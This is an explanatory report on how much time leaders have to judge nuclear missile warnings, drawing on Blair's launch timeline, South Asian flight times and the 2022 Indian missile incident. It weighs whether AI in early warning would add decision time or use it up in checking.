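# Minimum human decision time for AI-assisted nuclear early warning

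## Nuclear early warning, human decision and the idea of a time floor

Nuclear early warning means detecting a missile attack while the missiles are still in flight. The United States and Russia have run satellites and radars for this purpose since the Cold War, and China is building up its own. One aim of the warning is to let a leader fire back before the incoming warheads land. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, so a president who wants that option has only minutes to judge whether the warning is true. Software already does much of the processing that turns sensor data into a warning, and military planners want machine learning to do more of it.

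A decision-time floor is one proposed response to the short time leaders have to decide. It would bar anyone from ordering a nuclear launch based on a warning until a minimum interval for human checking and judgment has passed. No known treaty or public state policy sets such a floor in minutes, though many people have called for leaders to have longer.

### From a heat plume to a warning

Leaders receive warnings and control nuclear forces through a system of people, procedures, sensors and links known as nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The American system has more than 250 components, according to *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. These components include early-warning satellites, radars, command posts on the ground and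 in aircraft, phone lines and undersea cables. The system must meet the "always/never" standard, which requires that a president's launch order always get through and that no weapon ever go off by accident or without that order.

Read literally, the standard does not rule out a launch that a president orders because of a false warning, since the president has the authority to order it and the weapons work as intended. Knight-Boyle makes a similar distinction in *All the King's Weapons*, a study of launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists. She finds that locks, codes and two-person key turns make an accidental or unauthorised launch very unlikely, but that preventing a launch based on a miscalculation depends on the people involved.

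Tactical warning is sensor evidence that an attack has already begun. The first evidence comes from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a large rocket engine's plume soon after liftoff and send the data to ground stations. The stations pass it to the joint U.S.-Canadian air defence command (NORAD), the command centre in the Pentagon, and U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces. Roughly ten minutes after launch, radars at five sites in Greenland, the United Kingdom, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can track a long-range missile in the middle of its flight and estimate where it came from and where it will land.

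*Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Defense's official handbook, describes four steps between a raw detection and the president. Surveillance collects and reports events. Correlation combines sensor data with intelligence. In the warning step, staff confirm what the automated displays show by voice conference with the sensor sites. In the assessment step, the NORAD commander judges how likely it is that an attack on North America is in progress.

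This filtering exists because sensors make mistakes. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a redacted 2011 STRATCOM instruction that the Nautilus Institute obtained under freedom-of-information law. Newer rules may have replaced it, but the physical problem remains that sensors must pick out a launch against the aurora, solar glare and interference. Operators can adjust how readily the system reports an event, but according to the instruction, the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". In a regional war, commanders knowingly accept more false reports in exchange for faster warning of short-range missiles, because those missiles arrive so quickly. They want almost no false reports of an attack on the homeland. The false-alarm rate is therefore partly a choice, and shortage of time pushes people towards the riskier setting.

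The main protection against false alarms is dual phenomenology, the use of two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. Glare that triggers a satellite's infrared detector produces no radar echo, and a radar fault creates no heat signal for the satellite to detect. Both sensors are therefore much less likely to give the same false alarm than either is to give one alone.

Sources differ on how strict this rule is. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes a requirement that two sources confirm a missile before the United States retaliates. The Defense Department says only that two independent sources "help clarify the operational situation" and make the assessment as credible as possible. Knight-Boyle writes that officials notify the president within minutes of a launch if confidence is high enough, and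 notes that the president could order a strike before the radars have reported anything. Dual phenomenology probably governs how analysts rate a warning. Nothing in the public record suggests that it binds the president, who may not want to use up time waiting for the second sensor.

### Who gives the order, and when

In the United States, the president alone decides whether to order a nuclear strike. Military leaders and Congress do not have to agree and cannot overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises U.S. lawmakers. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

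Nuclear command structures differ between states. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes the Russian and American systems as vast, ageing and under a single decision-maker. India has a Nuclear Command Authority with a political council, chaired by the prime minister, and an executive council that supports it. Pakistan's prime minister heads its National Command Authority, whose military secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, runs nuclear matters. China has a simpler network with less Cold War hardware to replace, but it is moving towards the American and Russian model in one important respect. The Pentagon judged in December 2025 that China's radars and infrared satellites are meant to enable a counterstrike before an enemy's first strike can detonate.

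Launch under attack means retaliating after sensors report an attack but before its warheads arrive. "Launch on warning" usually means the same thing. The alternative is riding out the attack, or waiting until warheads have landed before deciding on retaliation. Russian military experts, however, commonly take "launch under attack" to mean retaliation after nuclear explosions have been confirmed.

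An American president may launch under attack or wait to retaliate until after a first strike. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that U.S. forces can withstand a first strike and that a president need not rely on launching under attack. That position may change with the Trump administration's review of nuclear strategy, which was still to come when the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* appeared in August 2026.

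Decision time is the time between a leader being told of a warning and the last moment an order would still take effect. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts put it at under ten minutes for an American president facing a large missile attack. A missile from a submarine close to the coast could arrive in half the time of one from Russia. In a memoir passage quoted by Knight-Boyle, Ronald Reagan recalled that he would have had six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope".

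These figures apply only to a leader who wants to launch under attack. A leader who has decided to ride out the attack has much longer, provided that the leader, the communications and enough of the weapons survive. Critics of launch under attack conclude that giving up the option would be the simplest way to get more time. Its defenders reply that a president can already choose to wait, and that having both options strengthens deterrence.

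### What kind of software, and how to check it

A decision-support system is software that informs or advises a person who keeps the formal power to decide. NC3 has long used such systems. Saltini and colleagues list programs that merge sensor feeds and characterise a threat, programs that track the readiness of nuclear forces, and programs that show commanders their options and the likely consequences. Others compose the launch message after a human has decided. When a missile report comes in, the software calculates trajectories, impact points and the time left for each weapon.

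People tend to call all of this "AI" when it gets more sophisticated, but the label covers at least three technologies, and each requires something different from a person who doubts its output.

Most existing automation follows fixed rules. The system generates an alert if a heat signature or trajectory crosses a preset threshold. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes current U.S. early warning as semi-automated in this sense. Rules can be wrong, and an unforeseen event can satisfy them, but people can inspect them. An engineer can read a rule beforehand and test it on difficult cases, and an officer on duty can ask which threshold the data crossed and by how much.

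A machine-learning classifier has no such rule to read. Its developers train it on labelled examples until it can sort new inputs, say into "missile" and "not a missile", usually with a score attached. Most of the checking has to happen in advance, by measuring its errors on data it was not trained on. During an alert, it matters whether the signal resembles anything in the training data, and a high score does not show that it does. Dumbacher calls good training data for early warning a notable challenge. Nobody has ever recorded a real nuclear missile attack, so examples of one have to come from test launches and simulations.

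Using a classifier to combine feeds from several sensors and reduce false alarms, as Saltini and colleagues expect of AI in this field, creates a further problem. Two sensors are valuable because they fail separately, but an error in a single model that combines their feeds can affect everything downstream. The people checking the model's output would therefore still need to see what the satellite and the radar each reported.

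Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, produce text, such as a summary of intelligence reports or an assessment of what an adversary intends. That text might influence how a leader interprets a warning even if the model never handles sensor data. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired U.S. Air Force lieutenant general, thinks this risk is more immediate than the models' apparent distance from nuclear weapons suggests, because their output can enter nuclear planning unlabelled. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options, and he judged the models of September 2025 too brittle and opaque for such work. Models have improved since, but checking a summary still requires someone with access to the underlying reports and time to read them and see whether they support it. AI agents, which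 take actions by themselves, are harder to check because a check on the output may come after the action, so limits on them have to be in place beforehand.

It is unclear how much of this has reached NC3. In July 2025, Saltini and colleagues thought it "highly likely" that the integration of advanced AI was already underway. Two months later, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, though he thought its use in neighbouring systems was almost certain. Saltini and colleagues largely inferred their view from STRATCOM's statements about modernisation and from partnerships between AI companies and the U.S. nuclear weapons laboratories. Those partnerships concern research and risk evaluation, so they are weak evidence about whether warning centres use AI. Dumbacher takes a position between the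 two, that most current upgrades replace analogue equipment with digital but that early warning is one of the likely exceptions.

### Human control is not human time

The standard reassurance is that a "human in the loop" will make the decision. Cortino and Murphy explain this idea in terms of authority and moral responsibility, with a person rather than a machine deciding on the use of lethal force. They add that no legal framework binds nuclear-armed states to it, although some governments have made political pledges, including the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

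The pledge specifies who decides but not how long they have. A president with twenty minutes to question a warning satisfies it, and so does a president with twenty seconds who approves whatever is on the screen, but the second has little chance of catching a mistake.

A promise of human control does not guarantee more time to decide. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told a Senate subcommittee that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. In the same testimony, which Shanahan quotes, he said that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". These statements are compatible. Faster processing could leave a president more of the available minutes to think, but it could also lead everyone to expect a quicker answer.

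In peacetime, the 2011 instruction that Hayes analysed required operators in the regional warning system to take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, before sending out a missile report. In a crisis or war, the site commander could cut this to one. Both procedures kept a human in the loop, but neither set a minimum time for thought, and the safeguard was weakest when a false report would do the most damage.

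Shanahan worries that a leader under pressure might be unable to stop and ask what part AI had played in the intelligence on the table. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, makes this worse, and he expects stress and time pressure to strengthen it. People need both enough time to examine what the software did and a way to do so.

### Two declarations and a missing number

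In July 2025, about 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts met in Chicago and issued a declaration on preventing nuclear war. The Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) asked all nuclear-armed states to ensure meaningful human control over nuclear command and to involve at least two people in any decision to use nuclear weapons. It separately asked them to "increase decision-making timelines" for determining whether information is reliable and whether using force is prudent.

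A year later, a second gathering, at the Vatican's Borgo Laudato Si', adopted a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). It warns that AI in nuclear systems "leaves little time for, or even replaces, human judgement in a crisis". Its proposals for AI mostly address the replacement of human judgement, not the lack of time. The part on responsible use rules out an automated final decision and calls for a treaty against the reckless integration of AI into nuclear command, so that human control remains meaningful. Time comes up three parts later, under disarmament, where the declaration asks states to "extend decision time", lower alert levels and move away from launch on warning. The proposed treaty has no explicit requirement about time, perhaps because the participants thought time depended more on how states deploy their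 forces than on what software they use.

Neither declaration specifies an amount of time or a baseline from which to measure an extension. A government that gave its president thirty more seconds to decide could claim to have satisfied both.

A floor would be harder to satisfy, because it compares two quantities. The time available is what remains of the missile's flight after subtracting the time for detection, notification, transmission of an order and the launch itself. The time required is how long people need to check a warning, understand it and deliberate, at a stated level of reliability. The margin is the time available minus the time required. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader has eight minutes available but needs twelve, so the margin is minus four minutes. Asking for longer decision time expresses a hope of gaining those four minutes, but a state that adopts a twelve-minute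 floor has already accepted that without them it will not launch on that warning and will ride out any attack.

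## Where the minutes go between a missile launch and a launch order

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) is the most detailed public attempt to break down a missile's half-hour flight time. Blair, a former launch officer for Minuteman, the American land-based intercontinental missile, goes through the steps that would follow a Russian launch, from the first satellite detection to the last American missile leaving its silo.

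The schedule is an estimate by one expert, Blair, who was a persistent critic of launching on warning. Official timings exist but are secret. The 2011 STRATCOM instruction that Hayes analysed has ten measures of the warning system's performance, but the government blacked out all ten before releasing the document. According to Hayes, they include how long a report takes to reach its users and how long a second type of sensor takes to detect the missile.

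### Detection and the first report

In Blair's schedule, an infrared satellite detects the missile about one minute after the enemy launches it. Minutes here and below are counted from that launch. By minute four, teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America, which gives them about three minutes to judge whether the signal is real.

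*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023) gives a single operator less than two minutes to evaluate and report a warning. The figure is weak evidence because it comes from a fictional scene built from open sources. It is compatible with Blair's three minutes, though, since the command centres presumably need part of that time to compare their operators' reports.

Radar confirmation comes much later, between minutes 10 and 15 according to Blair, because a ground radar cannot detect a missile that is still below its horizon. The first confidence report therefore has to rely on satellites and any intelligence already available.

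### Getting the president on the line

If confidence is medium or high, officials notify the president and dial advisers into a conference between minutes four and nine. This can take five minutes, longer than detection and assessment combined. Some of that time may go to asking the secretary of defense to approve the call, though the Pentagon's command centre can go straight to the president if the secretary is unavailable. Blair also describes a shortcut in which the STRATCOM commander calls the president directly, even on a mobile phone.

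*On the Precipice* (Hays 2026, a different author from Hayes) describes a formal process that begins with a conference to assess the warning data, followed by a missile attack conference to coordinate a response as the evidence gets stronger, and an execution conference to oversee the sending of orders. About a dozen senior officials and commanders are supposed to take part. Blair writes that they sometimes fail to join in time, in both real events and exercises, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

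At minute nine the STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat, the possible responses and their consequences, mainly how many Russian civilians each response would kill, and then recommends one. Blair allows one minute for all of this.

### From the decision to the launch

In Blair's timeline, the president has until minute 17 to decide. The president then spends half a minute telling the Pentagon war room which option to carry out and proving their identity with a code. The war room composes and transmits the order, which is about half the length of a tweet, by minute 20. Missile crews check the order against codes they hold, set the targets, unlock the missiles and send the launch signal by minute 22. The missiles leave their silos over the next five minutes, the last at minute 27, just as the first Russian warheads may begin to explode.

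Sources disagree widely about how long this final stretch takes:

- Blair allows ten minutes between the president's decision and the last missile's departure.
- A RAND report from 1975, which the National Security Archive (2019) published in a collection of declassified documents, has Minuteman missiles reaching high altitude "about seven minutes" after the decision.
- Falcone and colleagues give a minimum launch sequence of five minutes.
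- NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation that works on reducing nuclear risks, gives two minutes for land-based missiles.

Much of the disagreement is probably about what to count. Blair's two-minute figure is the time he allows the crews once they have the order. His five-minute figure runs from the president's decision to the first missile leaving its silo. Only the ten-minute figure includes launching the whole land-based force.

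This makes the deadline less sharp than it looks. On Blair's figures, a president who insisted on launching every land-based missile would have to decide by minute 17, but one who decided at minute 22 could still get the first few away. American submarines do not set the deadline at all in this schedule, because they start firing at minutes 35 to 40, after Russian warheads have landed. (NTI has them ready faster, in 12 minutes.)

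### What the estimates of the president's time count

Published estimates of the president's share of the half hour range from two minutes to nearly ten. The lowest comes from Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, a timeline the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies made for NTI. It gives the president "at best 2-3 minutes", which covers only weighing the options after officials have worked out whether the attack is real. The 2016 version on NTI's website carried a notice that NTI had not independently verified it.

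Blair gives seven minutes for the decision, from the end of the briefing at minute 10 to the deadline at minute 17. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives less than ten minutes for absorbing the information, reviewing the options and deciding, so its estimate includes the briefing. With the briefing added, Blair's figure is eight minutes, which agrees with the primer's estimate.

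Blair's schedule gives a president who waits for the radars almost the same decision time as Lewis's number, which looks like an outlier on its own. A president willing to decide on satellite data alone has the full seven minutes, but waiting for radar confirmation as well could use up most of them. If that confirmation comes at minute 15, only two minutes remain before the deadline.

Decision time in the full sense starts with the call to the president, which may come several minutes before the briefing. It lasts between 8 and 13 minutes on Blair's schedule, depending on when the call gets through. If a state adopted a ten-minute minimum counted from that call, it could still launch its whole land-based force before impact if the president picked up at minute four, but not at minute nine.

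Some larger estimates cover more than the president's decision. NTI's 18 to 28 minutes and the 25 minutes that Falcone and colleagues give are what remains of a half-hour flight after subtracting only the launch itself, so they also include the time for detection, assessment and notification.

None of these figures is an official measurement. The Congressional Research Service is repeating analysts' estimates. Even *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), the study Congress ordered on this subject, defines the shortest decision times only as "a limited number of minutes".

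Officials were more forthcoming in the early 1960s, when the United States had warning radars but no warning satellites and expected about 15 minutes' notice. In 1961 a senator asked Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, whether that was enough time to launch before impact. McNamara said it was. He thought there was time to assess the warning, convene the president and others, transmit the order and launch all the bombers on alert and some of the missiles. But the National Security Archive's summary of a White House planning study from about the same time describes 15 minutes as "hardly enough time" for leaders to assess the situation, decide and pass on the decision.

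The senator's question was about getting the weapons off the ground, and a president can order a launch in time to do that without having time to question the warning. This point appears in an internal critique of launch under attack written under President Carter, after satellites had lengthened the warning time. According to the critique, a president might manage to decide on retaliation that fast, but policy should not make such haste necessary.

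### What is known about Russia and China

Russian leaders have a similar amount of time, since American missiles on prompt launch can reach Russia in less than 30 minutes, according to Andreasen's *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear Use by Increasing Leadership Decision Time*. Missiles fired from Europe would arrive sooner. Soviet leaders feared this when the United States stationed Pershing II missiles in West Germany during the Cold War. The treaty that later banned such missiles no longer binds either country, and Andreasen warns that redeploying them would greatly reduce decision time.

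It is much harder to say how Russia would spend its half hour. The National Security Archive describes Soviet nuclear strategy as largely undocumented. Soviet officials at first considered launch on warning impossible because their sensors were not good enough. By the early 1980s they had some ability to launch under attack, mainly because they had hardened some missiles against the effects of nuclear explosions. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Russian strategy as the sensors improved, and the Archive thinks Vladimir Putin's remarks at a conference in October 2018 strongly suggest such a posture. None of this evidence gives a time in minutes for detection, notification or decision.

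The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) states that China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile 90 seconds after launch, with an alert reaching a command centre within three to four minutes. The Pentagon's use of "reportedly" suggests that it is passing on someone else's claim. If the figures are right, China's first alert comes about as fast as the American one in Blair's schedule.

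The Pentagon gives no figure for how long a Chinese leader would have to decide. It says that in December 2024 China launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, which it would need to be able to do to launch before incoming missiles hit. It also says China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles meant for such a launch.

China may also be saving time by dropping checks. The Jamestown Foundation judges that China probably does not require confirmation from two kinds of sensor, and reports that a missile-force research director won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. Acting on the satellite alert alone would save 6 to 11 minutes of waiting for radar, based on Blair's timings for the American system. But Jamestown's evidence comes mostly from technical papers, which may not reflect the rules in China's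 command centres.

### Flights too short for the schedule

Blair's schedule needs a flight time of about half an hour, but a submarine can fire from much closer. In the worst case, according to Lewis in *Night of Murder*, a missile on a low, flattened path would reach the United States in about ten minutes. On Blair's schedule, it would arrive just as the STRATCOM commander finished the briefing. To launch even one land-based missile before then, the president would have to give the order by minute five, within a minute of the earliest possible phone call.

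Officials would presumably skip or shorten some steps, and a submarine missile with a 15-minute flight would leave a few more minutes. A single missile aimed at Washington would not destroy silos far inland, so the deadline in that case is the moment it could kill the president. Blair expects stealthy Russian cruise missiles, fired from submarines near the coast, to escape detection for their entire flight, leaving no warning time.

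Missile flights between India and Pakistan are normally short. Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003), in *Early Warning in South Asia*, calculated flight times from likely launch sites to likely targets and found that a ballistic missile could arrive in as little as 300 seconds. They also found that the warning time from radars or infrared satellites would roughly equal the flight time, which at best would be long enough to confirm that the signal was genuine. Leaders would have no time to consult or deliberate, so any response before impact would have to be automatic.

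Later estimates are similar. Lewis estimates that a Pakistani Shaheen missile would reach New Delhi in about seven minutes and an Indian Pralay would reach Islamabad in less than six. Lewis thinks it extremely unlikely that a warning would reach either prime minister before the missile hit. A Scientific American article reports that a type of radar India bought from Israel could determine a missile's course within 110 seconds of launch. On a five-minute flight, that leaves just over three minutes to rule out an error, find the prime minister, get a decision and launch.

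| | Russian land-based missile to the United States | Submarine missile fired close to the United States | Ballistic missile between India and Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | About 30 minutes | Lewis: about 10 minutes in the worst case | Mian and colleagues: as little as 5 minutes; Lewis: just under 6 to about 7 |
| First detection | Blair: minute 1 | Minute 1 | Scientific American: radar has the course within 1 minute 50 seconds |
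| First confidence report | Blair: minute 4 | Minute 4 | No public figure |
| Leader told | Blair: minutes 4 to 9 | Minutes 4 to 9 | Lewis: very unlikely before impact |
| Leader briefed | Blair: minutes 9 to 10 | As the missile lands | No time |
| Radar confirmation | Blair: minutes 10 to 15 | Sooner, because the launch is closer to the radars | Mian and colleagues: at best, just enough time to confirm |
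| Latest order for the first land-based missile to leave before impact | Minute 22 | Minute 5 | No public figure |
| Latest order for all of them to leave | Minute 17 | None | No public figure |
| Left for the leader to deliberate | Lewis: 2 to 3 minutes; Blair: 7; Congressional Research Service: under 10 with the briefing | A minute at most, with no briefing | Mian and colleagues: none |
| Kind of figure | Experts' estimates, 2016 to 2024 | Lewis's flight time combined with Blair's pace for the other steps | Calculations from 2003 and later estimates |

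Flight times between India and Pakistan are less equal for cruise missiles. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* gives two to five minutes for BrahMos, a supersonic Indian cruise missile, to reach Pakistani territory, and 10 to 15 minutes for Pakistan's slower cruise missiles to reach India.

Pakistani writers and officers often quote shorter times. A blog post from CISS, a Pakistani think tank, gives a missile flight time of less than three minutes between India and Pakistan. In May 2026 Lieutenant General Nauman Zakaria, who commands one of Pakistan's army corps, told a security conference in Singapore that nuclear reaction times had shrunk from minutes to seconds. The published flight times do not support "seconds" for a missile aimed at either capital, though a leader could well have only seconds left after detection and checking. *Why compressed nuclear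 decision times should worry both India and Pakistan* (2026), an Indian response in ThePrint, accepted that the danger was real but pointed out that Europe had faced the same problem in the Cold War.

A minimum decision time is simpler to assess for South Asia than for the United States. If a leader has no time to deliberate before impact, a minimum of even a few minutes rules out launching on warning. *When early warning is no warning* (Mian and colleagues, 2004) went further and proposed that India and Pakistan agree not to install early-warning systems, because the systems would be of little use and would increase the danger of an inadvertent nuclear war.

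### The missile that landed in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. Kadidal and Gairola reported for the defence publisher Janes that Pakistan's air force detected it at 18:43 local time, soon after its launch from Sirsa in northern India, and that it came down near the town of Mian Channu at 18:50. Pakistani officers said 6 minutes and 46 seconds passed between detection and impact. The missile was over Pakistan for 3 minutes and 44 seconds of that time, according to Overt Defense's *India ‘Accidentally Fires’ Supersonic Missile, Impacts 124km Inside Pakistan* (2022).

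Pakistan had useful warning for only part of the missile's flight. DefenseMirror's *Indian Missile ‘Accidentally’ Lands in Pakistan* quotes an air vice-marshal who said that the missile at first seemed to be heading for an Indian firing range and turned towards Pakistan only after 70 to 80 kilometres. Until then, anyone tracking it would have had good reason to think it was a test.

The missile was unarmed, but Pakistan could not have known that from the radar track. An unnamed Pakistani official identified it as a BrahMos and called it nuclear-capable, according to the Arms Control Association's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*. Pakistan faced a single missile in peacetime, so the episode is weak evidence of how its commanders would interpret a similar track during a war.

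Pakistan did not retaliate. India's defence ministry blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (11 March 2022). That explanation came almost two days after the launch, according to the Institute of Strategic Studies Islamabad's *India's Accidental Missile Launch*. A Pakistani leader who felt bound to respond before impact would have had to act without it. Because Pakistan waited, it could examine the wreckage before responding.

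## What AI adds to the time available and what it takes away

On Blair's schedule, about three minutes pass between a satellite's first detection of a missile and the first official judgement of whether it threatens North America. Supporters of AI in early warning want software to shorten that step, so the president hears sooner and has longer to think. Critics reply that people would need the saved minutes, and perhaps more, to check the software's output.

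### Current and planned uses

There is little public evidence about whether any state uses machine learning in its nuclear warning system. The most direct claim that the United States does so is in *PONI Live Debate* (2025), the transcript of an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Sarah Mineiro, a specialist in military space systems, called it a "blanket fact" that missile-warning sensors and the systems that turn their data into an attack assessment already use AI.

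Whether AI is already in use may depend on what counts as AI. Mineiro used a definition from U.S. law that covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set. The fixed-rule software already in use could arguably qualify. Lin writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that nobody outside government knows how any particular country uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command and control. Mineiro and Lin could both be right if most of what Mineiro had in mind is older automation.

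Official statements suggest that the newer kind of AI had made little progress by 2025. In the testimony in which General Cotton promised to "accelerate" decisions, he also asked for data scientists and spoke of a chance to "bridge the gap" towards adopting machine learning in nuclear systems, according to the longer extract that Hays quotes. This wording suggests that he had probably not yet adopted it widely. More than a year later, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Their nuclear example of continuing progress is cybersecurity, which may protect a warning system but does not make it faster.

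Agahi's November 2026 overview describes three more specific uses AI could have in early warning. The first is filtering out false missile tracks. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the U.S. Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. The second is comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. The third is detecting odd patterns in sensor readings that suggest an instrument is broken. Only the first use comes with a named developer and customer.

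The most ambitious publicly known plan is for sensor fusion, which combines data from many sensors into one picture. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies to propose a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), the engine would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports, and produce alerts with confidence scores. It should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The alerts could go to an analyst for approval, to a person who only supervises, or straight into automated command systems.

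The five-second figure is a requirement for a product that the Pentagon had not yet chosen a company to build. It covers only the delay between data arriving and a result appearing on a screen, and excludes the time an officer needs to decide whether to believe that result.

Peck describes the project as a tool for missile defence. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying arm, is also developing space-based interceptors for missile defence. It has signed 20 agreements with 12 companies and plans a demonstration by 2028. The command says that satellite tracking and interceptors "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence" to keep up with faster and more manoeuvrable threats. Speed is easier to justify in missile defence, where waiting can mean missing the target and a false alarm may only waste an interceptor. The harm can be greater, as when the highly automated Patriot system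 shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. A specification written for interceptors is a poor guide to what a president needs, but the same fused picture could end up serving both missile defence and the president.

### How faster processing could help

Software cannot change a missile's flight time, but Mineiro argues that AI could leave people more of it for judgement. Computers are good at spotting patterns, classifying objects and calculating flight paths. If they did that work faster, the people in the chain could spend less of the half hour sorting data and more of it considering whether to respond and what would follow. Mineiro would keep humans responsible for the decision.

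Blair's schedule allows a rough estimate of the most time that faster initial assessment could save. Suppose software cut the three minutes of assessment to almost nothing and every later step kept its length. The president would come on the line between minutes 1 and 6 instead of minutes 4 and 9, and would have about ten minutes after the briefing instead of seven. Those three minutes would be a large improvement for someone deciding whether to start a nuclear war. Lewis's lower estimate leaves a president two or three minutes, so the same saving would roughly double the time to decide.

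The real saving would be smaller, because officers spend part of those three minutes confirming by voice with the sensor sites that the displays are correct. Faster computers would not shorten those conversations, and they would do little to shorten the longest step before the briefing, the five minutes it can take to reach the president and assemble advisers.

AI can save less time when a missile's flight is short. The Israeli-made radar that India bought needs up to 110 seconds to determine a missile's course. Even if better software eliminated that delay, a leader facing a five-minute flight would have only five minutes for everything else.

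AI might also prevent some of these emergencies. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The interviewees often mentioned better warning as an opportunity, because more sensors and better data fusion could produce fewer false warnings and faster true ones. A false alarm that software correctly dismisses before anyone calls the president takes none of the president's time. This may be the better argument for AI in early warning because it does not depend on deciding before a missile lands, though it does require that the software not dismiss a real attack.

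Software might also look for signs that an adversary is preparing to launch. That could in principle add hours, though it would not be tactical warning, because no attack would have begun. A leader could use those hours to telephone the other side or put advisers on standby, but launching on such a prediction would be a first strike.

### What checking costs

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that those who expect AI's speed to give a leader more time overlook the extra time people must spend verifying its output. Verification could cancel the gain or even leave the leader with less time than before.

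They give three reasons why people would have to check. First, a system's accuracy is a statistical average. Testing may show that a detector is nearly always right, but not whether it is right about the signal on the screen now, and one false positive could lead to nuclear war. Second, machine-learning systems sometimes make mistakes that a person looking at the same thing would easily avoid. Researchers have found many of these by deliberately searching for inputs that confuse a model. Third, people may need to understand the reasons for an output to judge whether it is true, and those reasons are hard to extract from neural networks.

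The disagreement comes down to a subtraction:

Net gain = processing time saved − extra checking time

Any warning system can make a rare mistake, including the one in use today, and American officers already confirm displays by voice and look for a matching radar track. The first reason therefore justifies checking in general but does not show that AI requires extra checking. The other two reasons are specific to machine learning and make a better case for extra checking time. Some software could make the second term negative. For example, if a fault detector correctly reports that a satellite's sensor has been failing all morning, analysts will need less time to investigate an alert from that sensor.

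The result also depends on when analysts check the AI's assessment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI cuts the initial assessment from three minutes to one, and that analysts then need four minutes to work out why the model classified a plume as a missile. If they finish before anyone calls the president, the call starts two minutes later than it would have without AI. If they work while officials are setting up the call, the call starts two minutes earlier than it would have without AI, and the analysts finish before the president comes on the line. But officials would then be waking the president over an alert that nobody had finished checking.

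AI is most likely to save more time than it takes to check its output when the difficulty is the volume of data. In a large attack, software could calculate hundreds of trajectories and impact points much faster than people could, and an analyst could compare a sample of them with the raw tracks. Checking is likely to take longer than the time saved when there is a single ambiguous signal and the model's verdict is hard to inspect. A leader would probably most want to question this kind of warning, such as one or two missiles on a quiet day.

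Mineiro proposes doing the checking in advance, with engineers vetting the analysis as thoroughly as possible "left of launch", military slang for before the missile takes off. This would help, because testing in peacetime takes nothing from the half hour. But there are no real examples to test on. Paul Scharre, Mineiro's opponent in the debate, warned that a system could look reliable in peacetime and then fail in a crisis. One expert interviewed by Shaw and colleagues wanted great care over synthetic data, meaning records of events that never happened. If a test is built on someone's guess about what an attack looks like, a passing result partly reflects how well the model fits that guess.

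Scharre agreed that buying time was an admirable goal but doubted that AI would achieve it. A leader who receives an algorithm's prediction must also decide how far to trust it. Analysts cannot do all of this checking for the leader, so some of it takes up the leader's own decision time, the most valuable part of the schedule.

Asking the model to explain its answer may not help much. Scharre noted that a language model's explanation can differ from what actually produced the answer. Reading the explanation takes time, and the reader may still learn little about whether the warning is true. Scharre said this would change if people could really inspect an AI's internal workings, but in January 2025 he thought that was a long way off.

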